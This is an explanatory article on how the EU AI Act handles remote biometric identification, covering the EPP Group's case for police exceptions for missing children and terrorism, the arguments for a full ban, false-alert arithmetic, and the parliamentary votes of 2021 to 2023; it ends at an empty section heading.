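# The EPP Group and remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act

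## Remote biometric identification and the rules first proposed for it

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. While the European Union was writing its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence it adopted in 2024, its institutions disagreed over whether police looking for a missing child or a suspect could scan the face of everyone who passes a camera. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group, the largest in the European Parliament, wanted to allow this in a few serious cases. In June 2023, a majority of the Parliament voted instead for what Euronews (2023) called a "blanket ban", though the final law contains exceptions.

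### How a search works

The legal definitions of RBI cover any bodily feature, but the debate has mostly been about faces. A live search begins with a watchlist, a set of photographs of the people the police want to find. A neural network turns each photograph into a face template, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Cameras then film a street, a station or a stadium entrance. The software finds each face in the image, computes its template in the same way, and compares it with every template on the watchlist.

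Each comparison yields a similarity score. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two templates, treated as vectors, which is close to 1 when they are nearly the same and close to 0 when they have little in common. When a score reaches the threshold the operator has set, the system raises an alert and shows the two pictures side by side. An officer then decides whether they show the same person and whether to stop anyone. A lower threshold finds more of the wanted people but also flags more strangers.

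The software has to measure everyone who passes the cameras to find the people on a watchlist. If 50,000 people walk past in a day and the watchlist holds 1,000 names, the system makes 50 million comparisons, nearly all of them involving people the police are not looking for.

In its draft of the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have verified and confirmed it. The system's logs would have to record when each search started and ended, which database it used, which images produced a match and who checked the result. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation of the draft's provisions by the AI-Regulation Chair, a French research group, reproduces these requirements.

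Real-time, or live, RBI captures biometric data, compares it and identifies people instantly or without significant delay. Post-RBI, also called retrospective identification, applies the same comparison later to recorded material, such as a station's CCTV footage from the evening of a robbery or a video from a bystander's phone. The Commission considered live use more serious and gave its reasons in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede a law's articles and guide their interpretation without creating rules. Live scanning can affect the private lives of a large part of the population and make people feel constantly watched, which may deter them from joining a demonstration. It also has immediate effects and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result.

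The Commission's proposal did not draw a precise line between live and recorded searches. It counted "limited short delays" as real-time, so that police could not avoid the rules by briefly delaying the video feed. But it did not specify in minutes or hours what a "significant delay" was, so the definition alone does not make clear whether a search of footage that is half an hour old counts as real-time.

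One-to-one verification uses the same kind of template, but it checks a person against a single record instead of searching a list of other people. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport, and a phone compares its owner's face with a stored one. The Council, which represents the member state governments, left such systems out of its definition of RBI because it considered them likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights. Parliament excluded them too.

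### The negotiators and the procedure

An EU law of this kind starts as a Commission proposal, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text. In Parliament, the internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) handled the AI Act jointly. Each had a rapporteur, the member who leads Parliament's work on a law. IMCO's was Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and LIBE's was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. The other political groups negotiate through shadow rapporteurs. Axel Voss of Germany and Deirdre Clune of Ireland negotiated for the EPP Group. Both rapporteurs' groups, along with the Greens/EFA (an alliance of greens and regionalist parties) and The Left, opposed the EPP's position on live facial recognition.

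The committees amend the proposal and vote on a report. The report goes to the plenary, the sitting of the whole Parliament, where members can try to change it again. The version the plenary adopts becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate. The law firm Linklaters explained after the committee vote that the file then enters its last stage, the trilogue, in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final wording. The Council enters with its own mandate, the "general approach", which the digital rights organisation CDT Europe describes as the political agreement between all member states on their negotiating position. Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* that trilogues on the AI Act began on the evening after the plenary vote of 14 June 2023.

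This order of events gave the EPP a second chance, because an idea rejected in plenary may return in the trilogue if the Council supports it. When Parliament voted, the Council's text had already contained exceptions for police use of real-time RBI for six months.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission's draft bears the date 21 April 2021, although EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the official record of the law's progress, lists its adoption under 22 April. Article 5 contained the draft's list of prohibited AI practices. Its paragraph 1(d) prohibited real-time RBI for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except where its use was "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives:

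- "the targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children";
- preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or preventing a terrorist attack;
- the "detection, localisation, identification or prosecution" of a perpetrator or suspect, if the offence is on the EU's list for the European arrest warrant and the member state concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

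The three-year test is based on the maximum sentence for the offence under national law, not the sentence a particular suspect is likely to receive. The arrest warrant list, from a 2002 framework decision, has 32 entries. It includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and human trafficking, but also fraud, swindling, product piracy, forgery of administrative documents and trafficking in stolen vehicles. The Commission conceded in a recital that live identification would be necessary and proportionate for these offences "to highly varying degrees". It kept the full list and left national legislators and whoever authorised each search to decide when live identification was justified.

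Before each use, police had to submit a reasoned request and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority in the country where the search was to take place. The court or authority could approve the request only if satisfied, on the basis of "objective evidence or clear indications", that the search was necessary and proportionate. It also had to weigh the harm likely without the search against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. Limits on time, place and the persons sought also applied. In a duly justified urgent case, police could start without authorisation and request it "only during or after the use". The draft set no deadline for that request and attached no consequence to a refusal, although a recital stated that police should apply as soon as possible.

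Under paragraph 4, police could use live identification only if their member state had passed a national law allowing it. That law had to set detailed rules on requests, authorisations and supervision, and specify the permitted objectives and offences. A country could adopt all of the exceptions, some of them or none.

The prohibition was narrow in other ways. It covered only use, whereas the neighbouring bans on manipulative systems and social scoring also covered placing a system on the market. It applied only to law enforcement, so a shop or a football club could scan its visitors without breaching it. It did apply to a wide range of places, because "publicly accessible space" meant any physical place open to the public, whether publicly or privately owned, including cinemas and shopping centres that charge for entry or set an age limit. The Commission did not prohibit post-RBI but classed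 it as high-risk, so police could use a system that met requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The proposed Act did not require them to get a court's permission first.

In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (2023), Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, two legal scholars at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked why the Commission appeared to trust private companies more than the police. The ban in the Commission's draft AI Act applied only to the police. Part of the answer is in a recital, which kept all other biometric identification under existing data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation already forbids companies to process biometric data to identify someone unless one of its listed grounds, such as explicit consent, applies.

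### The Council's position of December 2022

Ministers adopted the Council's position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022. Some sources date it to November, when the member states' ambassadors agreed on the text unanimously on the 18th, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records.

The governments kept the Commission's structure of a prohibition, three exceptions, authorisation and national opt-in, but changed the wording of the exceptions. In the clause on threats, they deleted "imminent", so that police would no longer have to show that the danger was about to materialise, and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. They rewrote the clause on perpetrators and suspects to cover locating or identifying "a natural person" for a criminal investigation, a prosecution or the execution of a penalty,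 which extended it to convicted people on the run. Besides the arrest warrant offences with their three-year threshold, a member state could now name other specific offences if its law punished them with a maximum of at least five years. The governments also deleted the words "including missing children" from the victims clause.

The Council was stricter than the Commission on urgent searches. Its text required police who started without authorisation to request it "without undue delay during use of the AI system", and to stop at once if the authority refused. The Council also extended the ban to anyone acting on behalf of law enforcement authorities, so police could not hand the scanning to a contractor. Other changes narrowed the scope of the rules. A recital said that prisons and border control areas did not count as publicly accessible spaces, and the Council excluded national security,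 defence and military purposes from the whole Act.

CDT Europe concluded that the Council had weakened the prohibition, whereas Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas saw no meaningful departure from the Commission's draft. The wording supports CDT Europe on the permitted grounds, since the Council expanded the clauses on threats and on criminal investigations. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas are right about the design, which still relied on case-by-case permission for a closed set of purposes.

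### The joint committees' text of May 2023

Parliament's joint committees abandoned that approach when they adopted their report on 11 May 2023. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the report would ban real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces without exception, and post-RBI except where police use it to prosecute serious crimes after judicial authorisation.

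The plenary kept both bans in June. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) prints the amendments next to the Commission's wording, and those on live identification are almost all deletions. Members ended the sentence after "publicly accessible spaces" and deleted the three objectives, which made the ban absolute. They also deleted the paragraphs on proportionality, authorisation and national opt-in, since no permitted uses remained. Removing the words "for the purpose of law enforcement" extended the ban beyond the police to shops, stadiums and every public authority.

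Parliament moved biometric identification in recorded footage from the high-risk category to the prohibited list, with one exception. The search had to be "strictly necessary", targeted and connected to a specific serious offence that had already taken place, and it needed judicial authorisation beforehand. These conditions were stricter than the Commission's for live scanning, because an independent administrative authority could no longer give the authorisation and there was no urgency clause.

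Parliament also changed the definition of a serious offence, replacing the 32 arrest warrant offences with the areas of cross-border crime listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. These are terrorism, organised crime, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of women and children, the illegal trade in drugs and weapons, corruption, money laundering, computer crime and the forging of means of payment. Murder, rape and kidnapping, all on the arrest warrant list, do not appear there by name. Detectives with footage of a killing could have run a face search only if the case fell within one of the listed areas, for example as an act of terrorism. Police looking for a missing child could not have run a live search, and could have searched recordings only if the disappearance was connected with a listed crime that had already happened.

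## The case for police exceptions and the case against them

Missing children were central to the EPP's case against that text. On the day of the committee vote, Axel Voss said in the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023) that the group wanted police to keep biometric recognition for finding victims of crime such as missing children, preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and investigating crimes. These uses match the three exceptions in the Commission's draft. *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), the European Parliament's transcript of the plenary debate on 13 June 2023, the day before the plenary vote, contains the fullest statement of both sides' reasons.

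### The EPP's reasons

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, told the chamber that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing, and argued that police need every instrument they can get to act quickly. Lenaers called the Commission's proposal "very balanced" because it kept a general ban with targeted exceptions, and presented the EPP's amendment as a return to that approach.

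AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that works on missing children, wrote to members asking them to restore the Commission's wording. Its letter used the same figure of more than 250,000 children reported missing in the EU each year, about one every two minutes. Its chairman, Frank Hoen, objected that the committees' text allowed RBI for crimes such as money laundering and corruption but not for saving a missing child's life. His objection is largely right for recorded footage, the only kind the committees let police search. Hoen also suggested tying the exception to an assessment of the risk to life, which could have made it narrower than the Commission's.

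The 76% figure covers only abducted children who died, a much smaller group than the 250,000, and neither Lenaers nor Hoen said how many such children there are. It shows that time matters, but not that a live search would find the child in time. Police would have to learn of the disappearance and obtain a usable photograph within three hours, and there would have to be cameras along the route. A supporter of the exception could answer that this is why the legal power and the equipment should exist beforehand.

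Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the left-wing groups of putting ideology before safety and said they would have to explain themselves to voters. Karlo Ressler, also of the EPP, thought that caution about AI was generally reasonable but that it was misguided to oppose using it to find missing children. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, added that countries with a history of terrorism have a national identity that the EU should respect. The Commission's draft allowed for this by letting each member state decide whether to adopt the exceptions.

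EPP members described different proposals. Schwab spoke of only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. Lenaers included serious criminals, and Didier specified people whose offences carry at least three years in prison. The difference is large because the Commission's third exception extended to offences such as fraud. The argument about a child's last three hours strongly supports an urgent rescue, but it does little to justify scanning a station for someone who committed fraud last year.

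### The reasons for a full ban

Brando Benifei opened the debate by arguing that live recognition cameras have no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and inaccuracy, especially for women, people who are not white, and children. If Benifei is right about children, the software is especially unreliable in searches for missing children, the use the EPP most wanted to allow. Karen Melchior of Renew thought the police already had efficient tools that did not infringe fundamental rights.

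Dragoş Tudorache ruled out mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing, saying of all three, "That's what China does, not us." Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP regretted that colleagues brought up China whenever someone raised a legitimate security concern. He said the EPP wanted specific exceptions under the European rule of law, and that nobody was proposing the Chinese or Russian model.

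Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA, asked members to picture the worst politician in their country and consider whether they would want that person to have "a remote control to such spying". Sirpa Pietikäinen, a Finnish member of the EPP, shared the concern. In a written statement, she endorsed a precautionary approach to facial recognition and warned of what might follow if extremists obtained the data or came to power.

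Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian speaking for the S&D, predicted that people who want to hide from AI systems will always find a way, "and always the innocent will suffer". As evidence, Vitanov described a Pentagon project in which a system failed to detect any of eight soldiers, some of whom somersaulted past it or hid in cardboard boxes. This is weak evidence about facial recognition, because detecting that a human is present is a different task from matching a face. The argument itself applies better to faces, because a kidnapper can wear a cap and a mask, while the people nearby have no reason to. It is less convincing when police are looking for a kidnapped child, who is not trying to evade anyone, though the abductor may cover the child's face.

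In closing, Benifei pointed to the committees' exception for recorded footage, which would still let the authorities act "when the worst happens". This responds to the EPP's argument in most criminal investigations, where a few hours' delay may not matter, but not in the case of an attack in preparation or a child whose disappearance police cannot yet connect to a crime.

Some members departed from the group lines described in Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian in Renew, opposed the full ban in writing and wanted courts to be able to authorise live recognition for especially grave crimes. He also feared that nobody in Europe would develop the technology if its use were banned there. Rob Rooken, from the right-wing ECR group, normally voted against EU legislation but supported this law, and wanted no biometric identification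 in public spaces, whether live or retrospective.

### Targeted searches and scans of everyone

Supporters of police exceptions called these searches "targeted", while opponents called them "mass surveillance". Both terms are partly accurate, because a search for one child has only that child's face on its watchlist but scans everyone who passes the cameras.

INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, regards measuring people's biometric features as a harm in itself. It cites the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, whose guidelines, adopted in April 2023, treat processing biometric data as a serious interference with rights whether or not the system finds a match. *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, classifies RBI in parks, streets, libraries and shopping centres as a form of biometric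 mass surveillance.

EPP members responded by proposing limits on the scan. Tom Vandenkendelaere of Belgium wanted prior permission from a judge and restrictions on time and place, and gave the examples of a missing child and a terrorist on the run after an attack. Pilar del Castillo Vera of Spain also asked for judicial authorisation and a time limit. Such limits reduce the number of people scanned, since two hours at the exits of one station would affect far fewer people than a month on every camera in a city. But the police would still be scanning people they have no reason to suspect.

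Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA, called the exceptions window dressing, because thousands of people are wanted under court orders at any given time. If each order could justify a search, the searches might overlap and keep the cameras scanning permanently. The Commission's proportionality test partly addressed this objection, since a strict court would be unlikely to approve permanent scanning. But the draft set no maximum duration or area for a search, so a lenient court could have approved very long or wide-ranging ones.

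Kolaja had a broader fear, that governments would record where people walk, which places they visit and whom they talk to. A watchlist search does not require such a record, because the software can delete each template that matches nobody. But the same cameras could create one if a later government changed the settings and the law. On this point, the EPP was defending one kind of search, and Kolaja was objecting to equipment that would make other kinds possible.

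### False alerts and accuracy per face

Breyer also claimed that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack, and that up to 99% of the suspicions it raised were false. He gave no source in the speech, but the percentage is arithmetically plausible even for accurate software.

Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera, one of them is wanted, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises about 100 false alerts (99,999 × 0.001). If it also recognises the wanted person, about 99% of its alerts are false, even though it has classified 99.9% of the passers-by correctly. Both figures are accurate, so a supplier could advertise the 99.9% and an opponent could quote the 99%.

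In general, if *N* innocent people pass, the system wrongly flags a proportion *f* of them, *W* wanted people pass and the system recognises a proportion *s* of those, then

share of alerts that are false = *Nf* / (*Nf* + *Ws*).

The result depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. In the table, the crowd stays at 100,000 and the system is assumed to recognise every wanted person.

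| Wanted people in the crowd | False-alert rate per face | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.01% | about 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.001% | about 1 | 50% |

A search for a single missing child will tend to produce a high share of false alerts because it has the fewest possible true matches. A longer watchlist adds possible true matches, but it also gives every passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of faces against a list of 1,000 names, each single comparison has about a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. With 10,000 names, the same software would wrongly flag about 1% of faces, and the 100 false alerts would become roughly 1,000.

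A system with a low overall error rate can still discriminate. If it wrongly flags 0.02% of one half of the crowd and 0.18% of the other half, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but 90 of the 100 false alerts fall on the second group. A low overall rate therefore does not by itself resolve Benifei's objection about women and people who are not white.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the police do next. An officer who compares the two pictures may dismiss the alert within seconds. Many people would accept 100 such checks, and even some mistaken stops, to find a kidnapped child, but far fewer would accept them to catch a suspected product pirate. This is another reason the first two exceptions are easier to defend than the third.

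### Tests and police trials in 2026

Developers are still improving the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known comparison of algorithms that search for one face among many. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, reported in September that a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, had risen sharply in the rankings. A single score can't show how good such a system is, because there is a trade-off between missing wanted people and flagging strangers. Poor light, a turned head or an old photograph can make both errors more common on the street than in a test.

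A trial by London's rail police supports each side on a different question. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match, whereas a false match rate of 0.1% would have produced about 500. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the true rate could be several times higher than one in half a million, but it would still be far below 0.1%. This result counts against critics' expectation of hundreds of false alerts.

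The same trial led to no arrests directly from facial recognition, which supports Benifei's point that the benefit is unproven. It also shows that the percentage of alerts that are false means little on its own. If the false match had been the only alert, 100% of the alerts would have been wrong, even though the error rate per face was tiny. The trial does not settle whether the technology could help in an emergency such as a child abduction, because these are so rare that half a million scans on the railway may not include one.

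Police in Western Australia were more positive. After three months of openly conducted live scanning with software from the Japanese company NEC, they spoke of a "tangible increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). The 900,000 scans measure only how much the police used the system. To support their claim, the police would need to compare crimes solved or prevented with those in similar places without the cameras, and separate the software's effect from that of the extra officers who usually accompany it.

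Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts part of each argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes the regulator's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, who sees "clear arguments" that live facial recognition can help police prevent and detect crime. She also warns that a false match can lead to a wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest, and that a growing number of forces are introducing the technology without experience using it in public places.

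Wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, show how the human check can fail. According to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), officers there treated candidate results as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest in the United States, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate independently. The Commission's requirement that two people confirm each identification is meant to address this problem. It would help if one officer were inattentive, but less if both trusted the software too much or both saw a close resemblance between strangers.

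### Whether courts and narrow purposes would contain the technology

For the EPP, the courts were the main protection against such misuse. Krzysztof Hetman of Poland wanted to allow searches only in strictly defined cases and with the approval of an independent court. Henna Virkkunen of Finland, who favoured a ban on mass surveillance, supported live recognition with a court's permission where people's health and safety were in serious danger. Hetman's condition was stricter than the draft the group wanted to restore, which did not always require a court's approval.

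Rooken argued that exceptions begin with terrorists, missing children and serious crime, then extend to other suspects, until step by step everyone is under surveillance. The Council's position offers some support for this prediction, since the governments had already widened the Commission's exceptions before any law existed. But they did so through an open legislative procedure in which Parliament could refuse, and a later majority could amend a total ban just as it could amend an exception.

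Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the Greens/EFA, asked Schwab about Russia, where police have used facial recognition to seize people in the metro and on the street for political reasons. Lagodinsky stressed that the Russian authorities, too, were applying criminal law. Schwab replied that the EPP wanted total surveillance to remain illegal and did not want to become like Russia or China. He thus answered the charge about the EPP's intentions, but Lagodinsky's objection was that a legal procedure protects people only while courts and governments respect its purpose. That objection is strongest in a member state whose courts are losing their independence.

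The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions and member states, has examined what the safeguards should be. It began work in January 2023, and FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes* describes the aim as a balanced assessment of selected police uses. Researchers analysed the law, interviewed police and other experts, observed police at work and surveyed the public. The research covered seven countries, according to Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*. The agency published its report on 30 September 2026. Italy began live use around the same time, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

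According to the summary in FRA's *Publications and Data*, RBI can support public security and protect people from crime, but it also poses serious risks to fundamental rights. Before police deploy a system, the agency calls for a comprehensive legal basis with defined purposes, independent oversight, fundamental rights impact assessments, and limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies or political gatherings. Because these are conditions for use, the agency's position is closer to the EPP's regulated exceptions than to Parliament's absolute ban. But the conditions are more demanding than the Commission's Article 5, which contained neither the impact assessments nor a specific rule for political gatherings.

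Another FRA report, *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (October 2026), gives reason to doubt that such conditions work automatically. It covers the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection rules for police, in all member states, and finds problems with understanding, compliance and supervision. It recommends clearer guidance, training and more resources for police, prosecutors and data protection authorities. The findings concern police data in general, but a force that struggles with the ordinary rules is unlikely to find the rules for live facial recognition easier.

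Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation that monitors European policing, argued in April 2025 that the adopted law leaves police and migration authorities many ways to use supposedly banned systems, behind a "silicon curtain of secrecy". Police often need to keep a search secret while it is in progress, since a suspect who knows about the cameras will avoid them, but the case for secrecy is weaker once the search is over. Unless authorities publish how many searches police request, how many a court refuses and how many lead to the right person, outsiders cannot tell whether the authorisation requirement limits police searches or whether requests are simply approved.

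## The votes of 2021 to 2023 and the dispute over an agreement

Parliament had divided over police facial recognition well before the June 2023 debate. In October 2021, six months after the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, members adopted a resolution drafted by Petar Vitanov of the S&D on the use of AI by police and courts in criminal cases. The resolution was not binding, but it was an early sign of where a majority on the AI Act might lie.

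### The 2021 resolution and Renew's change of position

According to MaltaToday's *EPP refuses call to ban public facial recognition systems for policing*, 377 members voted in favour, mainly from the S&D, Renew, the Greens/EFA and The Left. EPP members declined to support the text, and Malta's Nationalists, who sit in the EPP Group, voted against it. Agence Europe reported that Parliament had rejected amendments from some EPP members before the final vote.

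In the resolution, members called for a moratorium on police facial recognition systems that identify people, to last until the technical standards fully complied with fundamental rights. They exempted systems used strictly to identify victims of crime. Separately, they called for a permanent ban on automated recognition of individuals in public spaces. In a passage quoted by Biometric Update, a trade news site, they also asked the Commission to ban police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces".

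The exemption for victims was probably narrower than the EPP's missing-children clause, though it looks like a precedent for it. Identifying a victim can mean naming someone in a photograph, which does not require scanning a crowd. It was also arguable whether the phrase about mass surveillance covered targeted searches.

Renew's votes for the resolution did not commit it to a full ban in the AI Act. Early in 2022 Dragoş Tudorache, Renew's rapporteur on the Act, still opposed a full ban and saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in law enforcement. By September he had changed his mind. He told Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group now supported a ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. He said Renew had looked at exceptions for specific police uses and concluded that control and accountability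 would be very difficult.

The S&D, the Greens/EFA and The Left together held little more than a third of Parliament's 705 seats, but with Renew they held about half. After this shift, the EPP could keep the exceptions only by winning over members of those four groups or by relying on the parties to its right, which were divided.

### The April deal and the committee votes

The groups reached a political agreement on the whole AI Act on 27 April 2023. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* described a trade in the last days of the talks. Two weeks earlier, negotiators had discussed a ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications. The EPP opposed this ban, and the other groups dropped it. In return, the EPP accepted that the ban on remote biometric identification would also cover recorded footage, except in cases of serious crime and with a judge's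 prior approval.

That exception was a loss for the EPP compared with the Commission's draft, which required no court permission, but a gain compared with the complete ban on post-RBI that campaigners wanted. EDRi regretted the exception in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) and thought it was probably a concession made to secure agreement across the political spectrum.

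The joint committees voted two weeks later, on 11 May. They took a separate vote on biometric identification because the EPP opposed the ban. The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported a comfortable majority, with 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. Patrick Breyer of the Greens/EFA gave the result as 57:36:10, which appears in Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*. Breyer normally lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining, which would mean 36 members opposed the ban and 10 abstained.

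The ban passed on either count, but Breyer's order seems more likely. The EPP had 29 members in the final committee vote that day, so if only 10 members across all groups opposed the ban, at least 19 EPP members must have abstained or not voted, even though their group wanted to win. That is possible, but mass abstention would be an odd way to contest a ban.

The committees then adopted the whole report. Press accounts give 84 votes in favour, but the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83, with 7 against and 12 abstentions. Of the EPP's 29 members, 26 voted in favour. The Swedes Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé voted against, and Andreas Schwab abstained. The report contained no police exceptions for live searches. Jeroen Lenaers, Geoffroy Didier and Javier Zarzalejos voted for it, but all three defended police exceptions in the plenary debate a month later.

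The other groups were less united than the April deal suggested. Four members of The Left voted against the report and two abstained. Three Renew members abstained, including Andrus Ansip, who later opposed the full ban in writing. On the right, three members of the ECR and four of the nationalist Identity and Democracy (ID) group supported the report.

### Whether the EPP broke its word

Members had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification*. That week the EPP tabled several that would restore exceptions for live searches, and the other groups accused it of breaking the agreement.

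An unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv that "the agreement was no group amendments" and feared that other groups would now reopen the text too. An EPP representative called the accusation fake news and said the group had kept some flexibility on biometric identification, including the right to table these amendments. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations* relays both statements. Lenaers told The European Conservative there was nothing wrong with proposing new clauses. Other groups denied ever agreeing to the flexibility the EPP described.

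Euractiv's April article is the best evidence on the disputed agreement because it predates the quarrel. In it, a parliamentary official said that all groups would have to support the compromise and could not table alternatives. But the article called the EPP "the only partial exception". The group had promised not to table "key" votes that might threaten its support for the whole law, though it might still try to change the ban on searching recorded footage.

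This account partly supports each side. The EPP had some freedom to table amendments, so the rule the official stated without exceptions in June was too broad. But the freedom described in April concerned recorded footage, and the EPP used it to challenge the ban on live identification. The group could answer that its amendments were not "key" votes in the agreed sense, because it later supported the law without them. None of these accounts quotes a written agreement, and if the negotiators agreed only verbally, each side could easily have had a different idea of what the exception covered.

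The compromise on recorded footage came before the committee vote of 11 May. Euractiv had described it in April, and Agence Europe's report on the vote lists it as part of the text adopted that day. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* instead placed the compromise after the vote, which makes it look as if the EPP lost the vote, received a concession and then reopened the subject anyway.

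After the April deal, the EPP openly opposed the ban on live searches in committee, then tabled its amendments in June. The other groups therefore knew in May, particularly from Axel Voss's public statement, that the EPP had not accepted the ban. They may still have expected it to accept its defeat in committee and not try again in plenary. Agence Europe described the amendments as a surprise.

Volpicelli (2023) reported in Politico that the EPP Group filed the amendments over the objections of its own members in charge of the file, who had to keep negotiating with the other groups and had an obvious interest in being seen to honour a deal. EDRi, which campaigned for the ban, repeated press reports that the EPP wanted to appeal to conservative voters before the 2024 European elections. The timing fits that explanation, but the group had opposed the ban on live identification throughout the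 negotiations, so it would have wanted the exceptions even without an election.

### The amendments and the votes of 14 June

The EPP's amendments would have allowed live RBI for three purposes. The Irish Times described them as the targeted search for missing people, including children; the prevention of terrorist attacks; and the identification of people who commit crimes that carry a sentence of at least three years. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, described the third as the detection of criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. The accounts probably differ because the Commission's draft had combined the sentence and warrant tests. Police would also have needed judicial approval.

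The first exception may have been wider than the Commission's, which covered only victims of crime. The press reports refer to missing people in general. If the reports reflect the wording accurately, police could also have searched for an adult with dementia who had wandered off, even if they did not suspect a crime.

The EPP also proposed a recital stating that, in extraordinary circumstances, the "substantial benefits to society", and in particular children's safety and lives, could outweigh the risks of live identification. The recital would have put the EPP's reasoning into Parliament's position.

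Parliament's procedure gave the EPP two ways to oppose the ban. The committees had created the ban by amending the Commission's proposal, so a majority could reject those amendments and keep the Commission's exceptions. Alternatively, a majority could accept the ban and add new exceptions. Parliament voted on both kinds of amendment, and the EPP lost each time.

The table lists the reported figures next to the amendments they most probably concern. The numbers come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), which identifies each amendment by its place in the text.

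| Question | For | Against | Figures from | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on real-time RBI | 335 | 235 | Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso | probably 220–223 |
| Exception for missing people | 268 | 300 | The Irish Times | possibly 801, first part |
| EPP recital on the benefits of RBI | 233 | 327 | Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso | probably 800 |
| Ban on automated behavioural surveillance | 277 | 306 | Breyer | 790 |

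Only the last match is certain, because *Historic vote* (Breyer, 2023) linked the result to amendment 790, which would have widened the bans and was not an EPP proposal. The other three matches are inferences. Amendments 220 to 223 concern the point of Article 5 that contains the ban, and amendment 800 would have followed recital 18, in the part of the Commission's draft on live identification. Amendment 801 would have added a new provision after Article 5, and Parliament split it into parts, which would fit a separate vote on missing people.

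The figures are not entirely certain. EDRi put the majorities in the votes on biometric surveillance at between 38 and 94. The reported margin for the recital is 94, but the margins for the ban (100) and for missing people (32) fall outside that range. EDRi may have counted a different set of votes. The minutes of the sitting, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), record only that Parliament approved the text and refer to an annex for the results.

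If the press figures are right, the exception for missing people came much closer to passing than the recital that made the general case for live identification. The exception would have passed if 17 of its 300 opponents had switched sides, whereas the recital needed 48 to switch. At least 33 members who supported searches for missing people did not vote against the ban as a whole. This suggests that the EPP might have done better by proposing only the exception for missing people, where its arguments were strongest. The press reported only that the other two exceptions failed.

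The press reports do not break these votes down by group, so they do not show how many EPP members dissented or how many members on the right supported the exceptions. But the EPP had about 177 seats, so at least 90 of the 268 votes for the missing-people exception came from outside it. Some opposition also came from the right. Markus Buchheit, a member of Germany's AfD, which then sat in the ID group, told The European Conservative that support for live facial recognition showed how "authoritarian" many EPP members had become.

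### Why most of the EPP supported the whole text

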